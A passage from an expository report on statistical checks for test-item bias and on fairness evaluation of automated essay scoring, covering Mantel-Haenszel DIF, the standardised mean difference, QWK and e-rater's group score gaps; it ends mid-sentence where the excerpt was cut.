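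For an item with several score points, such as an essay, the expected score E(U | θ, group) replaces the probability. The three questions in the table have no DIF under this definition, regardless of their raw gaps.

The definition refers to θ, which nobody can observe, so analysts use a stand-in called the matching variable, usually the total test score. Zieky (2003) argues in *A DIF Primer*, a guide to ETS's practice for non-specialists, that people with the same total are reasonably closely matched on whatever the test measures, though they may not be identical.

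### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

In 1959 Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a way to study the causes of disease while holding other differences between patients constant. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test items. The analyst sorts test-takers by total score and, at each score level, counts how many in each of the two groups succeeded and failed on the item. This gives a two-by-two table for each level. A real test may have dozens of levels, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, each group has 100 people at each level.

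| Level | Group | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reference | 40 | 60 |
| Low | Focal | 30 | 70 |
| High | Reference | 80 | 20 |
| High | Focal | 70 | 30 |

At the low level, the reference group's odds of success are 40 to 60 and the focal group's are 30 to 70. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.56. At the high level it is 1.71. The procedure pools the levels into one figure. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, state the formula in this form:

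pooled odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N).

At each level, A and B are the reference group's successes and failures, C and D are the focal group's, and N is the total number of people in both groups. The top of the fraction is (40 × 70)/200 + (80 × 30)/200 = 26. The bottom is (60 × 30)/200 + (20 × 70)/200 = 16. The pooled odds ratio is 26/16, or 1.625. An item without DIF would have a ratio of about 1.

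ETS reports the result on its own scale of item difficulty, called the delta scale:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(pooled odds ratio).

The logarithm turns a ratio of 1 into zero and treats the groups symmetrically, so ratios of 2 and 1/2 give values of equal size and opposite sign. Because of the minus sign, a negative value means the item is harder for the focal group. Here the value is −2.35 × 0.486, or about −1.14.

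The next step is to test whether chance could explain the difference. If group membership made no difference, the reference group should have about half of the successes at each level, since it has half of the people. That is 35 at the low level and 75 at the high level, or 110 in all, but it has 120. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square statistic compares this excess of 10 with the variation that chance would produce. Its value here is 4.33, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

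ETS puts each item in one of three categories, which Zieky defines as follows:

- A: the value is smaller than 1.0 in either direction, or does not differ significantly from zero.
- B: every item that is in neither A nor C.
- C: the value is at least 1.5 in either direction and significantly greater than 1.0.

The example belongs in category B. The boundaries of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89. If half of the focal group at a given level answers an item correctly, about 60 percent of the matched reference group does so at the first boundary and about 65 percent at the second.

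The category depends on sample size as well as the size of the difference. With the same percentages but only 50 people per group at each level, the value is still −1.14, while the chi-square statistic falls to 1.93 and the item moves to category A. An A can therefore mean either that an item works similarly for both groups or that too few people took it to show a difference.

According to Zieky, ETS's test developers choose category A items first and use B items when the A items cannot cover the required content. They may use a C item only if the content requires it and they judge that bias did not cause the DIF. They must record the reason, and a second reviewer must agree. If ETS finds a C item after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on that test examine it before ETS reports scores, and ETS drops it from the scoring if they think it may be unfair. The Golden Rule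 standard, by contrast, sorted questions by a fixed numerical rule.

### When the difference changes with proficiency

Pooling works well when the odds ratio is similar at every level, as it is in the example. Testing specialists call this uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the difference changes with proficiency and may even change direction. If the low level stays the same, but 70 people in the reference group and 80 in the focal group succeed at the high level, the item favours the reference group among weaker test-takers and the focal group among stronger ones. Both sums in the formula equal 21, so the pooled odds ratio is 1 and the item appears to have no DIF.

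In 1990 Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed logistic regression as a way to detect both kinds. With S as the total score and G as 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group, the model is

ln(odds of success) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G).

If b₃ is zero, b₂ measures a uniform difference. If b₃ is not zero, the difference between the groups depends on the score. A test for both kinds of DIF is worse at detecting uniform DIF than a test designed only for that kind. Kondratek and Grudniewska (2014) ran simulations in *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection and effect size* and found that the Mantel-Haenszel test had more power to detect uniform DIF than a method that fits a curve for each group's chance of success.

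### Essays and other items with several score points

Zwick, Donoghue and Grima (1993), in *Assessing Differential Item Functioning in Performance Tests*, warned that some essays and practical tasks may be more likely than multiple-choice questions to pick up skills the test is not meant to measure, though some people had hoped these tasks would be fairer. Because an essay is not simply marked right or wrong, analyses of differential item functioning have to compare average scores instead of using tables of successes and failures.

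The standardisation method, which Neil Dorans and Edward Kulick developed at ETS and published in 1986, makes this easy. For a right-or-wrong item, it subtracts the reference group's proportion correct from the focal group's at each level, then averages the differences, weighting each level by its share of the focal group. In the two-level example, the difference is −10 percentage points at both levels, so the average is also −10 points. For an essay, mean scores replace proportions.

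The next table applies the method to an invented essay scored from 1 to 6.

| Matching level | Share of focal group | Share of reference group | Focal mean | Reference mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 3.3 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
| High | 20% | 50% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |

The unmatched means are 2.93 for the focal group and 3.62 for the reference group, a gap of 0.69. Most of this gap exists because more of the focal group is at the low level. The matched difference, weighted by the focal group, is 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.18. Weighting by the reference group would give −0.09, because few of its members are at the level where the difference is largest. The focal group's weights are the sensible choice for measuring how much the item disadvantages that group.

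Dividing the matched difference by the standard deviation of the item scores gives the matched mean difference, z:

z = Σ w(focal mean − reference mean) / SD,

where w is the focal group's share at each level. If the standard deviation in the example is 1 point, z is −0.18. Dorans and Alicia Schmitt called their 1991 version of the index the standardized mean difference. That name invites confusion, because in automated scoring it usually refers to a comparison of machine and human averages that matches test-takers on nothing.

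Mantel had published a suitable significance test in 1963. At each level, the analyst adds up the focal group's item scores and subtracts the number of focal test-takers multiplied by the mean score of everybody at that level. The analyst then sums these differences over all levels, squares the total and divides the square by the variance of the total to get a chi-square statistic. Thayer and Zwick (1994) discuss this test as a possible method for ordered scores, along with descriptive measures of size, in *Evaluation of the Magnitude of Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items*. The usual categories resemble those for right-or-wrong items. A significant item is in category B if the absolute value of z is above 0.17, and in category C if it is above 0.25. The example is in category B if Mantel's test is significant. Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo (1997) later compared the matched mean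 difference with two other measures of size in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items*.

### What if the matching score is biased?

Both methods assume that people with the same matching score are equally proficient, which is false if the test is biased. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) based their defence of the Golden Rule settlement mainly on this objection in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*. Shapiro had been Golden Rule's consultant and the other two belonged to its law firm, but these ties do not affect whether the objection is valid.

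They describe a test of 100 questions, of which 80 are fair and 20 favour group A. Suppose a person's chance of answering a fair question correctly is p, whatever their group, and members of group A have an extra 25 percentage points on each of the 20 biased questions. A member of group B with a p of 0.60 scores about 60. A member of group A can score 60 with a p of only 0.55, because the biased questions add five points to their score. Among people who score 60, group A therefore does 5 percentage points worse on each of the 80 fair questions, which makes those questions appear biased against it. The other 20 appear to favour group A by 20 percentage points, when the true figure is 25.

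This happens because matching people on a total score that includes every question forces the matched gaps to add up to zero, as they do here: 80 × (−5) + 20 × 20 = 0. A DIF analysis can therefore show that some questions favour a group more than other questions do, but not that the whole test favours it.

To correct for this, according to Zieky, ETS runs the analysis twice. The first run identifies questions with high DIF values, and analysts remove these from the total before matching people again. This works in the example because it removes the 20 biased questions and leaves the 80 fair ones. But if 60 questions were biased, the fair questions would show a gap of 15 points and the biased ones a gap of only 10, so the first run could remove the fair questions. If all 100 were equally biased, no question would show any DIF.

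Shapiro and colleagues conclude that these methods measure a question's bias only relative to the rest of the test. They are right, and better statistics cannot solve this problem without information from outside the test. They also think the usual way of choosing questions can make the problem worse. Developers prefer questions that correlate highly with the total score, and if the groups differ on the total because some questions are biased, those questions will tend to have the highest correlations. Zieky answers the charge of circularity by saying that other evidence has to establish that the total score is valid. For a university admission test, that evidence might include studies of later grades like Cleary's. Shapiro and colleagues reply that licensing tests almost never have a trustworthy measure of job performance.

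### Tests with few essays

Matching people on total score also works poorly when a test has only a few essays, even if every essay is fair. If there is just one essay, the total score is the essay score, so people matched on it cannot differ on the essay. If there are two that count equally, any gap against a group on one comes with an equal gap in its favour on the other, and no one can tell from the data which essay is the problem.

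An analyst could leave out the essay under study and match on the others. But a few essays measure proficiency poorly, because people do well on some tasks and badly on others. Peh and colleagues call the size of this effect the most important empirical result in their summary of research on performance tests. It matters because the best estimate of someone's proficiency lies somewhere between their own score and their group's average. For a matching score S with reliability ρ,

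expected θ = ρS + (1 − ρ) × group mean.

If the groups' means differ, people from different groups with the same S still differ in proficiency, on average by (1 − ρ) times the difference in means. Suppose one essay score has a reliability of 0.4 as a measure of proficiency and the focal group averages one standard deviation lower in proficiency. Ten essays together have a reliability of 0.87, so matching on ten other essays would make a fair essay appear to disadvantage the focal group by about 0.08 standard deviations. Two essays have a reliability of 0.57, so matching on two would give a false difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, around the threshold for category C.

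Many tests with essays also have a multiple-choice section, which usually gives a more reliable matching score but may measure a different skill. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching on the total score mostly matches people on algebra, so the geometry questions may show DIF merely because the groups differ in geometry. Matching people on a reading or grammar score to check an essay for DIF has the same problem, since two groups that read equally well may not write equally well.

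### DIF and separation

Separation compares responses with the same true score, while DIF analysis compares people with the same proficiency. The distinction matters little for a multiple-choice question, which has an answer key, but a machine-scored essay can show DIF for two different reasons.

Suppose that an essay question asks about a sport that one group knows better. Members of the other group may be equally good writers and still produce weaker essays on that topic. If the program gives every essay exactly its true score, it satisfies separation perfectly, yet its scores show DIF because the topic put one group at a disadvantage. In algebraic terms, at any given proficiency,

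gap in M = gap in T + gap in (M − T).

The first part comes from the question and the responses to it, and the second from the scoring program. If the −0.18 in the essay example came from machine scores, and trained raters' scores of the same essays showed a matched difference of −0.15, only −0.03 would come from the program. Random rater errors average out, so the gap in human ratings estimates the gap in T. Separating the two parts therefore requires a DIF analysis of human ratings as well as machine scores.

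A gap of zero in the second part is still a weaker condition than separation. It means the program's errors average the same in both groups at a given proficiency, but those errors could depend on group among essays of the same quality.

### Why a flag does not identify the cause

Zieky writes that no statistic can determine whether a question is biased. He gives the example of a question about breast cancer on a licensing test for nurses, which women may find easier than equally able men do. If all nurses ought to know the answer, the question is fair despite the DIF, but it might be unfair on a test of general knowledge. ETS's records also show that questions about military matters tend to be harder for women than for matched men. ETS's developers would keep such questions out of a general skills test, but a test of American history has to cover wars.

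Some items are also flagged by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, notes that when only about 5 percent of a test's items are flagged, a sizeable proportion of those flags could be false. Stricter thresholds would reduce false flags but miss more items with real DIF. A single flag also does not establish that the total score is unfair. *Differential Item Functioning*, a statistics tutorial, points out that items favouring different groups can partly or fully cancel out across a test.

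Finding that a question shows DIF does not explain why. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) discusses an SAT mathematics question from the 1980s about basketball, which about 27 percent more boys than girls answered correctly. This raw difference is not itself evidence of DIF. But if the question did show DIF, a more useful explanation than "gender" might be that boys at the time had more exposure to the sport. Another example, a 2019 algebra question from New York State, required students to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. A student who was still learning English could know the algebra but not those words.

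Suk and Lyu replace group membership with something that a teacher or test developer could change. For an algebra question, they split English learner status into two parts. The first is knowledge of everyday English words, which affects the answer directly and has nothing to do with algebra. The second is the ability to follow mathematics lessons taught in English, which affects the answer by changing how much algebra the student learns. Only the first makes the question unfair. The second produces a real difference in what the test measures, even if the schooling behind that difference is unfair.

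Suk and Lyu try the idea on the answers of 2,200 American adults to a 12-question mathematics test. Two of the questions use words for numbers, such as a "quarter" of a mile and a "dozen" books. They divide people by whether they scored at least half marks on a vocabulary test, and both the Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression flag the two questions as harder for the group with weaker vocabulary. The difference remains significant after adjusting for household income and college education (p = 0.003 and 0.012), and they attribute it to vocabulary.

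That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the word "cause" implies. It assumes that, once income, education and mathematical ability are held constant, nothing else associated with a small vocabulary, such as having gone to a worse school, affects the answers to these two questions. The matching is also doubtful, because the estimate of ability comes from only the other ten questions. In Suk and Lyu's own simulations, matching on 60 questions gave results close to those from matching on true ability, but matching on 30 gave noticeably different results because of measurement error.

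An experiment would need fewer assumptions. Suk and Lyu suggest giving some students a short pre-test lesson that links "bi-" with two and "tri-" with three. If a random half of the English learners received the lesson and did better on the bicycle question than equally able classmates who had not, vocabulary would be at least part of the cause.

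## Mean-difference checks on machine-scored essays, 1999 to 2012, and their use since

By the late 1990s testing companies routinely checked multiple-choice questions for DIF. For essay-scoring programs they used a simpler check, comparing each group's average machine score with its average human rating. ETS began using e-rater on essays for the GMAT, the business school admission test, in February 1999. Evidence appeared the same year that e-rater's scores for some groups differed from those of human raters.

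### Groups that e-rater and human raters scored differently

*Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (Burstein and Chodorow, 1999) examined e-rater's scores on essays from the Test of Written English. E-rater agreed with human readers about 92 percent of the time, as often as the readers agreed with one another. But e-rater gave Chinese speakers higher scores than the readers did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower ones.

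*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) found that a much newer version of e-rater still overscored one large group, test-takers from mainland China. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali had presented work on the question to NCME in 2009. They sampled about 3,000 issue essays, which argue for a view, and another 3,000 argument essays, which criticise someone else's argument, from the GRE, the graduate school admission test. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) give the main figures in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*. On the six-point scale, issue essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. Differences for most other countries were trivial. On the argument essays, African American test-takers averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters. On TOEFL, the English test for foreign students,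 e-rater scored speakers of Arabic and Hindi lower than human raters did.

Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that coaching schools in mainland China were teaching students to memorise long passages of grammatical, all-purpose text. Human raters mark such text down when it is off topic, but e-rater could not detect it. Consistent with this explanation, the difference was much smaller for Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland, and smaller on the argument essays, where general-purpose text is harder to use. ETS had exposed the same weakness in an earlier experiment by inviting writing experts to trick e-rater. Of the 30 essays they wrote to earn undeserved high scores, 26 scored higher with the program than with human readers. Repeating the same paragraphs several times worked especially well.

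ETS researchers looked at the problem again using GRE essays from July 2009 to February 2010. These are some of the averages for issue essays:

| Group | Essays | Human mean | E-rater mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.03 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.07 |
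| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.03 |

A program that pulled every score towards the middle would overscore any group with low human ratings. That cannot explain the Chinese result, because test-takers in Taiwan and Korea had even lower average human scores and almost no gap between human and machine scores.

The Chinese essays were longer than average and contained more language errors, but e-rater scored their organisation and vocabulary highly. Five expert raters then rescored about 400 essays by test-takers from China and Taiwan and by African American test-takers, drawn from those on which e-rater and human raters disagreed most. Their comments suggested that e-rater gave too much weight to length and too little to language errors. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, add that human raters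 seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater computes a weighted sum of features. For instance, a rater might give an essay full of errors no more than a 3, however long it is, but in a weighted sum length can make up for the errors.

None of this settles whether e-rater or the raters were right about a given essay.

### The 2012 framework and its limits

In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), Williamson, Xi and Breyer asked testing companies for five kinds of evidence before using a scoring program on a high-stakes test: the program's fit with the purpose of the test, its agreement with human ratings, its relation to independent measures, how well its scores generalise across tasks and test forms, and the consequences for test-takers, including subgroups. They also said that machine scores should correlate at least 0.70 with human ratings, and that this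 correlation should be no more than 0.10 below the one between two human raters. The overall machine and human means should lie within 0.15 standard deviations of each other.

ETS's evaluation of e-rater for the GRE, which Williamson co-wrote, shows how the company applied this to groups. It made four comparisons:

- The difference between a group's mean machine score and its mean human rating, with a limit of 0.10 standard deviations.
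- How well machine scores predict a human rating in each group.
- How well they predict something outside the essay in each group, such as scores on other parts of the test.
- Whether the scores that test-takers would finally receive differ by group under the proposed way of combining human and machine scores.

Only the first has a numerical limit for groups. The second and third can also miss a serious bias if the analyst judges prediction by correlation. For example, a program that took half a point off every essay from one group would leave the correlations within that group unchanged.

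The evaluation covered more than 750,000 essays written between September 2006 and September 2007. E-rater's scores differed notably from human raters' scores for two groups. They were up to 0.60 standard deviations higher for test-takers in China on issue essays, and up to 0.18 lower for African American test-takers on argument essays. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) applied similar statistics to the TOEFL in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the TOEFL*.

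For the GRE, ETS responded by keeping e-rater's scores out of the reported score. One person rates each essay, and if e-rater's score is within half a point, the human rating stands. Otherwise a second person rates the essay and ETS averages the two human ratings. ETS expected between 40 and 50 percent of essays to need the second rating. This policy, known as check scoring, was slightly less accurate than averaging one human rating with e-rater's score. Among 5,950 people who took the GRE twice, check scoring came within half a point of their writing score from the other occasion 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for the average of the human rating and e-rater's score.

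ETS found no group differences of concern under check scoring, but the machine can still influence scores. Suppose an essay deserves a 3 and e-rater gives it 3.6. Raters give it a 2, a 3 or a 4 with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent. A rating of 4 is within half a point of e-rater's score and stands. A rating of 2 or 3 triggers a second human rating, and the two are averaged, so only the low ratings are corrected. The expected score is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.1. The machine's error of 0.6 has therefore raised the expected score by 0.1, although only human ratings enter the average.

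### Calculating the standardised mean difference

The first of the four comparisons is the standardised mean difference, or SMD. For a group g,

SMD = (mean of M in g − mean of H in g) / SD.

A positive value means that the machine scores the group higher, on average, than human raters do. Analysts use two versions of the denominator, and ETS's guide, *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), describes both. One is the standard deviation of the human ratings in the whole sample. The other is the square root of the average of two whole-sample variances, that of the human ratings and that of the machine scores.

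Some analysts use the group's own standard deviations, which can affect the result more than the choice between those two. For the Chinese issue essays above, the standard deviation was 0.58 for human ratings and 0.76 for e-rater's scores, or 0.68 combined, so the 0.45-point difference becomes an SMD of about 0.67. If the standard deviation in the whole sample were 0.9, the same difference would give an SMD of 0.50. Using the group's own standard deviation therefore produces a larger SMD when its members' essays vary less in quality than those in the whole sample.

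ETS also uses a variant that standardises each set of scores before comparing them:

The standardized mean difference for a group g is SMD(z) = mean in g of [(M − mean of M) / SD(M)] − mean in g of [(H − mean of H) / SD(H)], where M is the machine score, H is the human score, and the means and standard deviations inside the brackets are taken over all test takers.

The means and standard deviations inside the square brackets come from the whole sample. This variant ignores any difference in spread between machine scores and human ratings, and such differences are common. In one of ETS's case studies, human ratings had a standard deviation of 0.96 and machine scores 0.75. Suppose the overall means are equal and a group is one standard deviation below average on both. The group is 0.96 points below average in the human ratings but only 0.75 points below in the machine scores. The ordinary SMD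 is 0.21/0.96, or 0.22, more than twice the limit, and the variant is zero. The variant is the better choice if the testing company will rescale the machine scores to match the human ratings before using them. If the company reports the machine scores unadjusted, the group does gain 0.21 points.

Comparing human and machine means for the whole sample reveals very little, because developers usually fit the program so that its average equals the human average, which makes the overall SMD close to zero. The differences between machine and human scores must then cancel out across groups, weighted by group size. If the program scores a group that makes up 5 percent of the sample 0.45 points higher than human raters do, it scores everyone else only about 0.02 points lower on average. A large majority group will therefore almost never fail the check.

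### Why the SMD caught on

The SMD needs only one human rating per response, because rater errors average out over a large group. It needs no matching variable, so it works on tests with only one or two essays. It also shows whether a group's average would change if the program replaced the raters, which a testing company is bound to ask.

Published limits and free software made the check easier still. Madnani and colleagues released RSMTool, an open-source program that reports on a scoring model, including its performance in each group. To demonstrate it on a public set of essays, they had to invent the writers' native languages because the data contained no information about groups. Researchers outside the testing companies often could not check fairness because they lacked this information.

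### What agreement statistics miss

Developers also report quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, which measures agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between M and H) / (mean squared difference if the same scores were paired at random).

The random pairing gives var(M) + var(H) + (mean of M − mean of H)². A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

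A high overall QWK is weak evidence of agreement within a small group, for the reason already given for PRMSE. Even when QWK is computed separately for each group, it can miss a large mean difference. Suppose machine scores and human ratings in a group have the same mean, a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.8. The mean squared difference is 0.4 and QWK is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.80. If every machine score in the group is then lowered by half a point, the mean squared difference rises to 0.65 and the denominator to 2.25, so QWK falls to 0.71. That still meets the framework's minimum of 0.70, but the SMD is −0.5, five times the limit.

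QWK can also make a program look worse for a group that it scores equally well. If the mean squared difference in a second group is again 0.4, but the essays are more alike, so that both variances are 0.5, QWK is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.60. The machine's disagreements with the raters are no larger than before, but QWK is lower because it measures them relative to the variation in scores, which is smaller in this group.

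Passing both checks does not guarantee accuracy either. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, mention an item with an excellent QWK (0.86) and SMD (0.01) but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

### Errors that cancel

The SMD's main defect is that it averages over good and bad responses. In an invented example, groups A and B each write 100 weak essays and 100 strong ones, and the mean human scores are the same in both groups.

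| Essays | Human mean | Machine mean, group A | Machine mean, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weak | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 strong | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| All 200 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The standardized mean difference is zero in both groups, but a strong writer in group B gets 0.3 points less than an equally strong writer in group A, and a weak writer in group B gets 0.3 points more than an equally weak writer in group A. These differences violate separation at both levels of quality.

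A difference of 0.3 points can matter a good deal at a cut score. Suppose the machine's scores for strong essays have a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, and a university requires 4.5. About 95 percent of group A's strong writers would reach it, compared with 75 percent of group B's. Group B's weak writers gain nothing in return, since their average of 2.3 is far below the requirement.

The result also depends on who takes the test. If the program scored essays the same way the following year but 80 percent of group B's essays were strong, the group's average difference would be 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.18 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that is an SMD of −0.12, and the program would fail the check.

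A program that treats equally good essays alike can also fail the SMD check. Suppose the machine overscores all weak essays by 0.3 points and underscores all strong ones by 0.3, regardless of the writer's group. A group in which 80 percent of the essays are weak then has an SMD of +0.12, and a group in which 80 percent are strong has one of −0.12. Both are outside the limit, even though no writer's score would change if they belonged to the other group. The SMD is closer to sufficiency than to separation, since a program whose scores are right on average at every score point in each group will have an SMD of zero.

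### Small groups

With few responses, the SMD is mostly noise. If machine scores and human ratings have equal standard deviations and a correlation of r, the standard error of the SMD in a group of n responses is roughly

√(2(1 − r) / n).

The table uses r = 0.75, about the lowest correlation Bridgeman and colleagues found between e-rater and a human rater on GRE issue essays in any gender or ethnic group of American test takers.

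| Responses in group | 95% margin of error | Chance of failing if the true SMD is 0 | Chance of passing if the true SMD is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.20 | 32% | 30% |
| 200 | ±0.10 | 5% | 16% |
| 800 | ±0.05 | under 0.1% | 2% |

A company that checked ten separate groups of 50 would be almost certain to flag at least one, even if the program had no bias against any of them. It would also miss nearly a third of the groups whose true SMD was 0.15.

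McCaffrey and colleagues also recommend looking at confidence intervals. In one of their case studies, two essay questions had SMDs above 0.10 for a racial or ethnic group. The testing programme accepted the question with an SMD of 0.12 because the group was small and reviewers found nothing wrong with the question. It stopped using the other, at 0.145, because the group was large, the wording was potentially troublesome and the effect on reported scores was substantial. The second decision is easy to defend. The first rests mainly on the reviewers' judgement, because a small group makes the SMD uncertain but doesn't make it harmless. If the group had 50 members, its true SMD could have been anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.32.

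WestEd, an American education research organisation, recommends collecting extra responses from small groups. This is the best remedy where enough people in the group take the test. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring*, published in the *Journal of Educational and Behavioral Statistics* in December 2025, offers a statistical alternative. It combines empirical Bayes estimation with loss functions and reports that this method outperforms traditional approaches, partly because it is robust to small samples.

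Empirical Bayes methods in general use the results for all the groups to improve the estimate for each one. In the simplest version, the analyst estimates how much true SMDs vary between groups and pulls each observed SMD towards the average of them all:

adjusted SMD = w × observed SMD + (1 − w) × average SMD,

where w = (variance of true SMDs) / (variance of true SMDs + squared standard error).

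Suppose true SMDs average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and two groups both have an observed SMD of 0.15. For a group of 50, w is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2 and the adjusted value is 0.03. For a group of 800, w is 0.8 and the adjusted value is 0.12. Under these assumptions, the probability that the true SMD is beyond 0.10 in either direction is about 6 percent for the small group and about 81 percent for the large group.

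A loss function turns such probabilities into a decision by assigning a weight to each kind of mistake. If missing a biased program is four times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should flag a group whenever the probability of bias exceeds 1 in 5. In the example, the analyst would flag the large group and pass the small one. Making explicit how bad each mistake would be is an improvement on a fixed limit of 0.10, which is the same for groups of 50 and 50,000.

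Borrowing information is risky because it assumes the groups resemble one another. For the GRE essays, most groups had differences close to zero, but mainland China was far from the rest. If only 50 essays from mainland China had been available, a method of this kind would have pulled their SMD strongly towards zero, and more strongly the more alike the other groups looked. A fairness check should find small groups with unusual problems, so an adjusted value is no substitute for more data.

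### What testing programmes require now

The SMD remains the usual check. It was the only fairness check in a competition to score reading answers from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what school pupils know. A program with errors like those in group B above would have passed that check. In 2024 the Texas Education Agency used three statistics (exact agreement, QWK and the SMD) to evaluate its combination of human and machine scoring for state school tests. WestEd advises reporting SMDs and correlations for each group of students.

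More recently, Burstein and LaFlair (2025), who both work at Duolingo, offered guidance in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* that connects the long-standing testing requirements of validity, reliability and fairness with newer ideas about responsible AI. A testing company that follows such principles still has to choose a statistic and a limit.

ETS's guide is more specific about the analyses but sets no single limit for all tests. It notes that companies commonly use 0.10 or 0.15 for group SMDs, and says that the right limit depends on what is at stake and how much the machine score contributes to the result. It also suggests fitting a separate scoring model for each group, as an exercise, to see whether the features that predict human ratings differ between groups. It lists comparing machine scores across groups for responses with the same human rating as another possible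 check, which would expose the errors that cancel in the example. McCaffrey and colleagues add that matching on true scores may be more appropriate, because single ratings are unreliable. They expect 0.10 or possibly 0.15 to be a useful limit for that comparison too, but leave establishing one to future research.

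## First conditional checks: matching on the observed human rating, 2017 to 2021

To compare similar responses, analysts can more easily match on the human rating than on the true score, which they cannot observe. ETS researchers published a check that matches on the human rating two years before ETS's guide listed it as a possibility. In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) compared this check with two measures that do no matching. The check ranked real speech-scoring programs in the opposite order from one of the unmatched measures.

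### Three measures as regressions

All three measures start from the error, M − H, and estimate the share of its variation that group membership accounts for. This share is the R² of a regression. It lies between 0 and 1 and should be 0 for a fair program.

- Overall score accuracy: regress the squared error, (M − H)², on group. The value is above 0 if the program makes larger errors in some groups than in others.
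- Overall score difference: regress the error itself, M − H, on group. The value is above 0 if the program scores some groups higher or lower than human raters do, compared with the rest.
- Conditional score difference: regress M − H on the human rating alone, then on the rating and group together. The measure is the increase in R².

The overall score difference is close to the SMD. The conditional score difference is a rough test of separation that uses H in place of T. Loukina and colleagues did not require independence and left sufficiency to later work.

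The conditional measure can also miss differences between groups, because its regression estimates a single difference for each group, averaged over all ratings. In the earlier example of errors that cancel, group B's gains and losses of 0.3 points average zero, so the conditional measure is zero. Overall score accuracy would detect the problem if the scores were otherwise equally variable, since group B's mean squared error would be 0.09 higher. Adding an interaction between rating and group, as in the logistic regression test for non-uniform DIF, would also detect it.

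### Four artificial programs

The data came from a large test of spoken English. Each person answered six questions, speaking for 45 seconds or a minute on each, and trained raters scored each answer from 1 to 4. Loukina and colleagues selected equal numbers of native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. All of them took one of the same two versions of the test, so that differences between questions would not be mistaken for differences between language groups. This gave them 26,710 responses from 4,452 people, and they set aside a quarter for evaluation.

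They began with four artificial programs whose fairness they knew in advance. Each was a linear regression that predicted the human rating. The random program used a random number. The near-perfect program used the human rating with a small random error added, and the good program used the human rating with a larger one. The country program used only the person's native country and the country where they took the test. The table gives the percentage of variation in errors that native language accounted for, with a dash where the effect was not significant.

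| Program | Correlation with human rating | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 2.0 | 18.9 | – |
| Near-perfect | 0.97 | – | 1.2 | – |
| Good | 0.83 | 0.3 | 5.8 | – |
| Country | 0.44 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 20.7 |

The country program is the only one of the four that uses where people come from, and it has the best overall score difference. A regression on country gives each group roughly its average rating, so the errors in each group average close to zero. But an excellent Japanese speaker gets the same score as an average one, and only the conditional measure detects this.

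The random program looks bad on the overall measure for a different reason. Human raters gave German speakers an average of 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29, but random scores average about the same in both groups, so on average the program scores German speakers too low and Japanese speakers too high. Its conditional difference is zero because its scores are equally random for everyone. A worthless program can therefore pass the conditional check, so a testing company needs separate evidence of accuracy.

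The good program would worry a testing company most, because it is blind to language and still fails the usual SMD check. Its SMD was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, both outside the limit of 0.10. Like any imperfect regression, it pulls scores towards the middle. Measured in standard deviations, its average error was +0.35 for responses that raters scored 1, +0.17 for those scored 2, −0.05 for those scored 3 and −0.29 for those scored 4. Raters gave a 4 to 41 percent of the German speakers' responses, a 3 to 54 percent and a 2 to 5 percent. Weighting the errors by these shares gives

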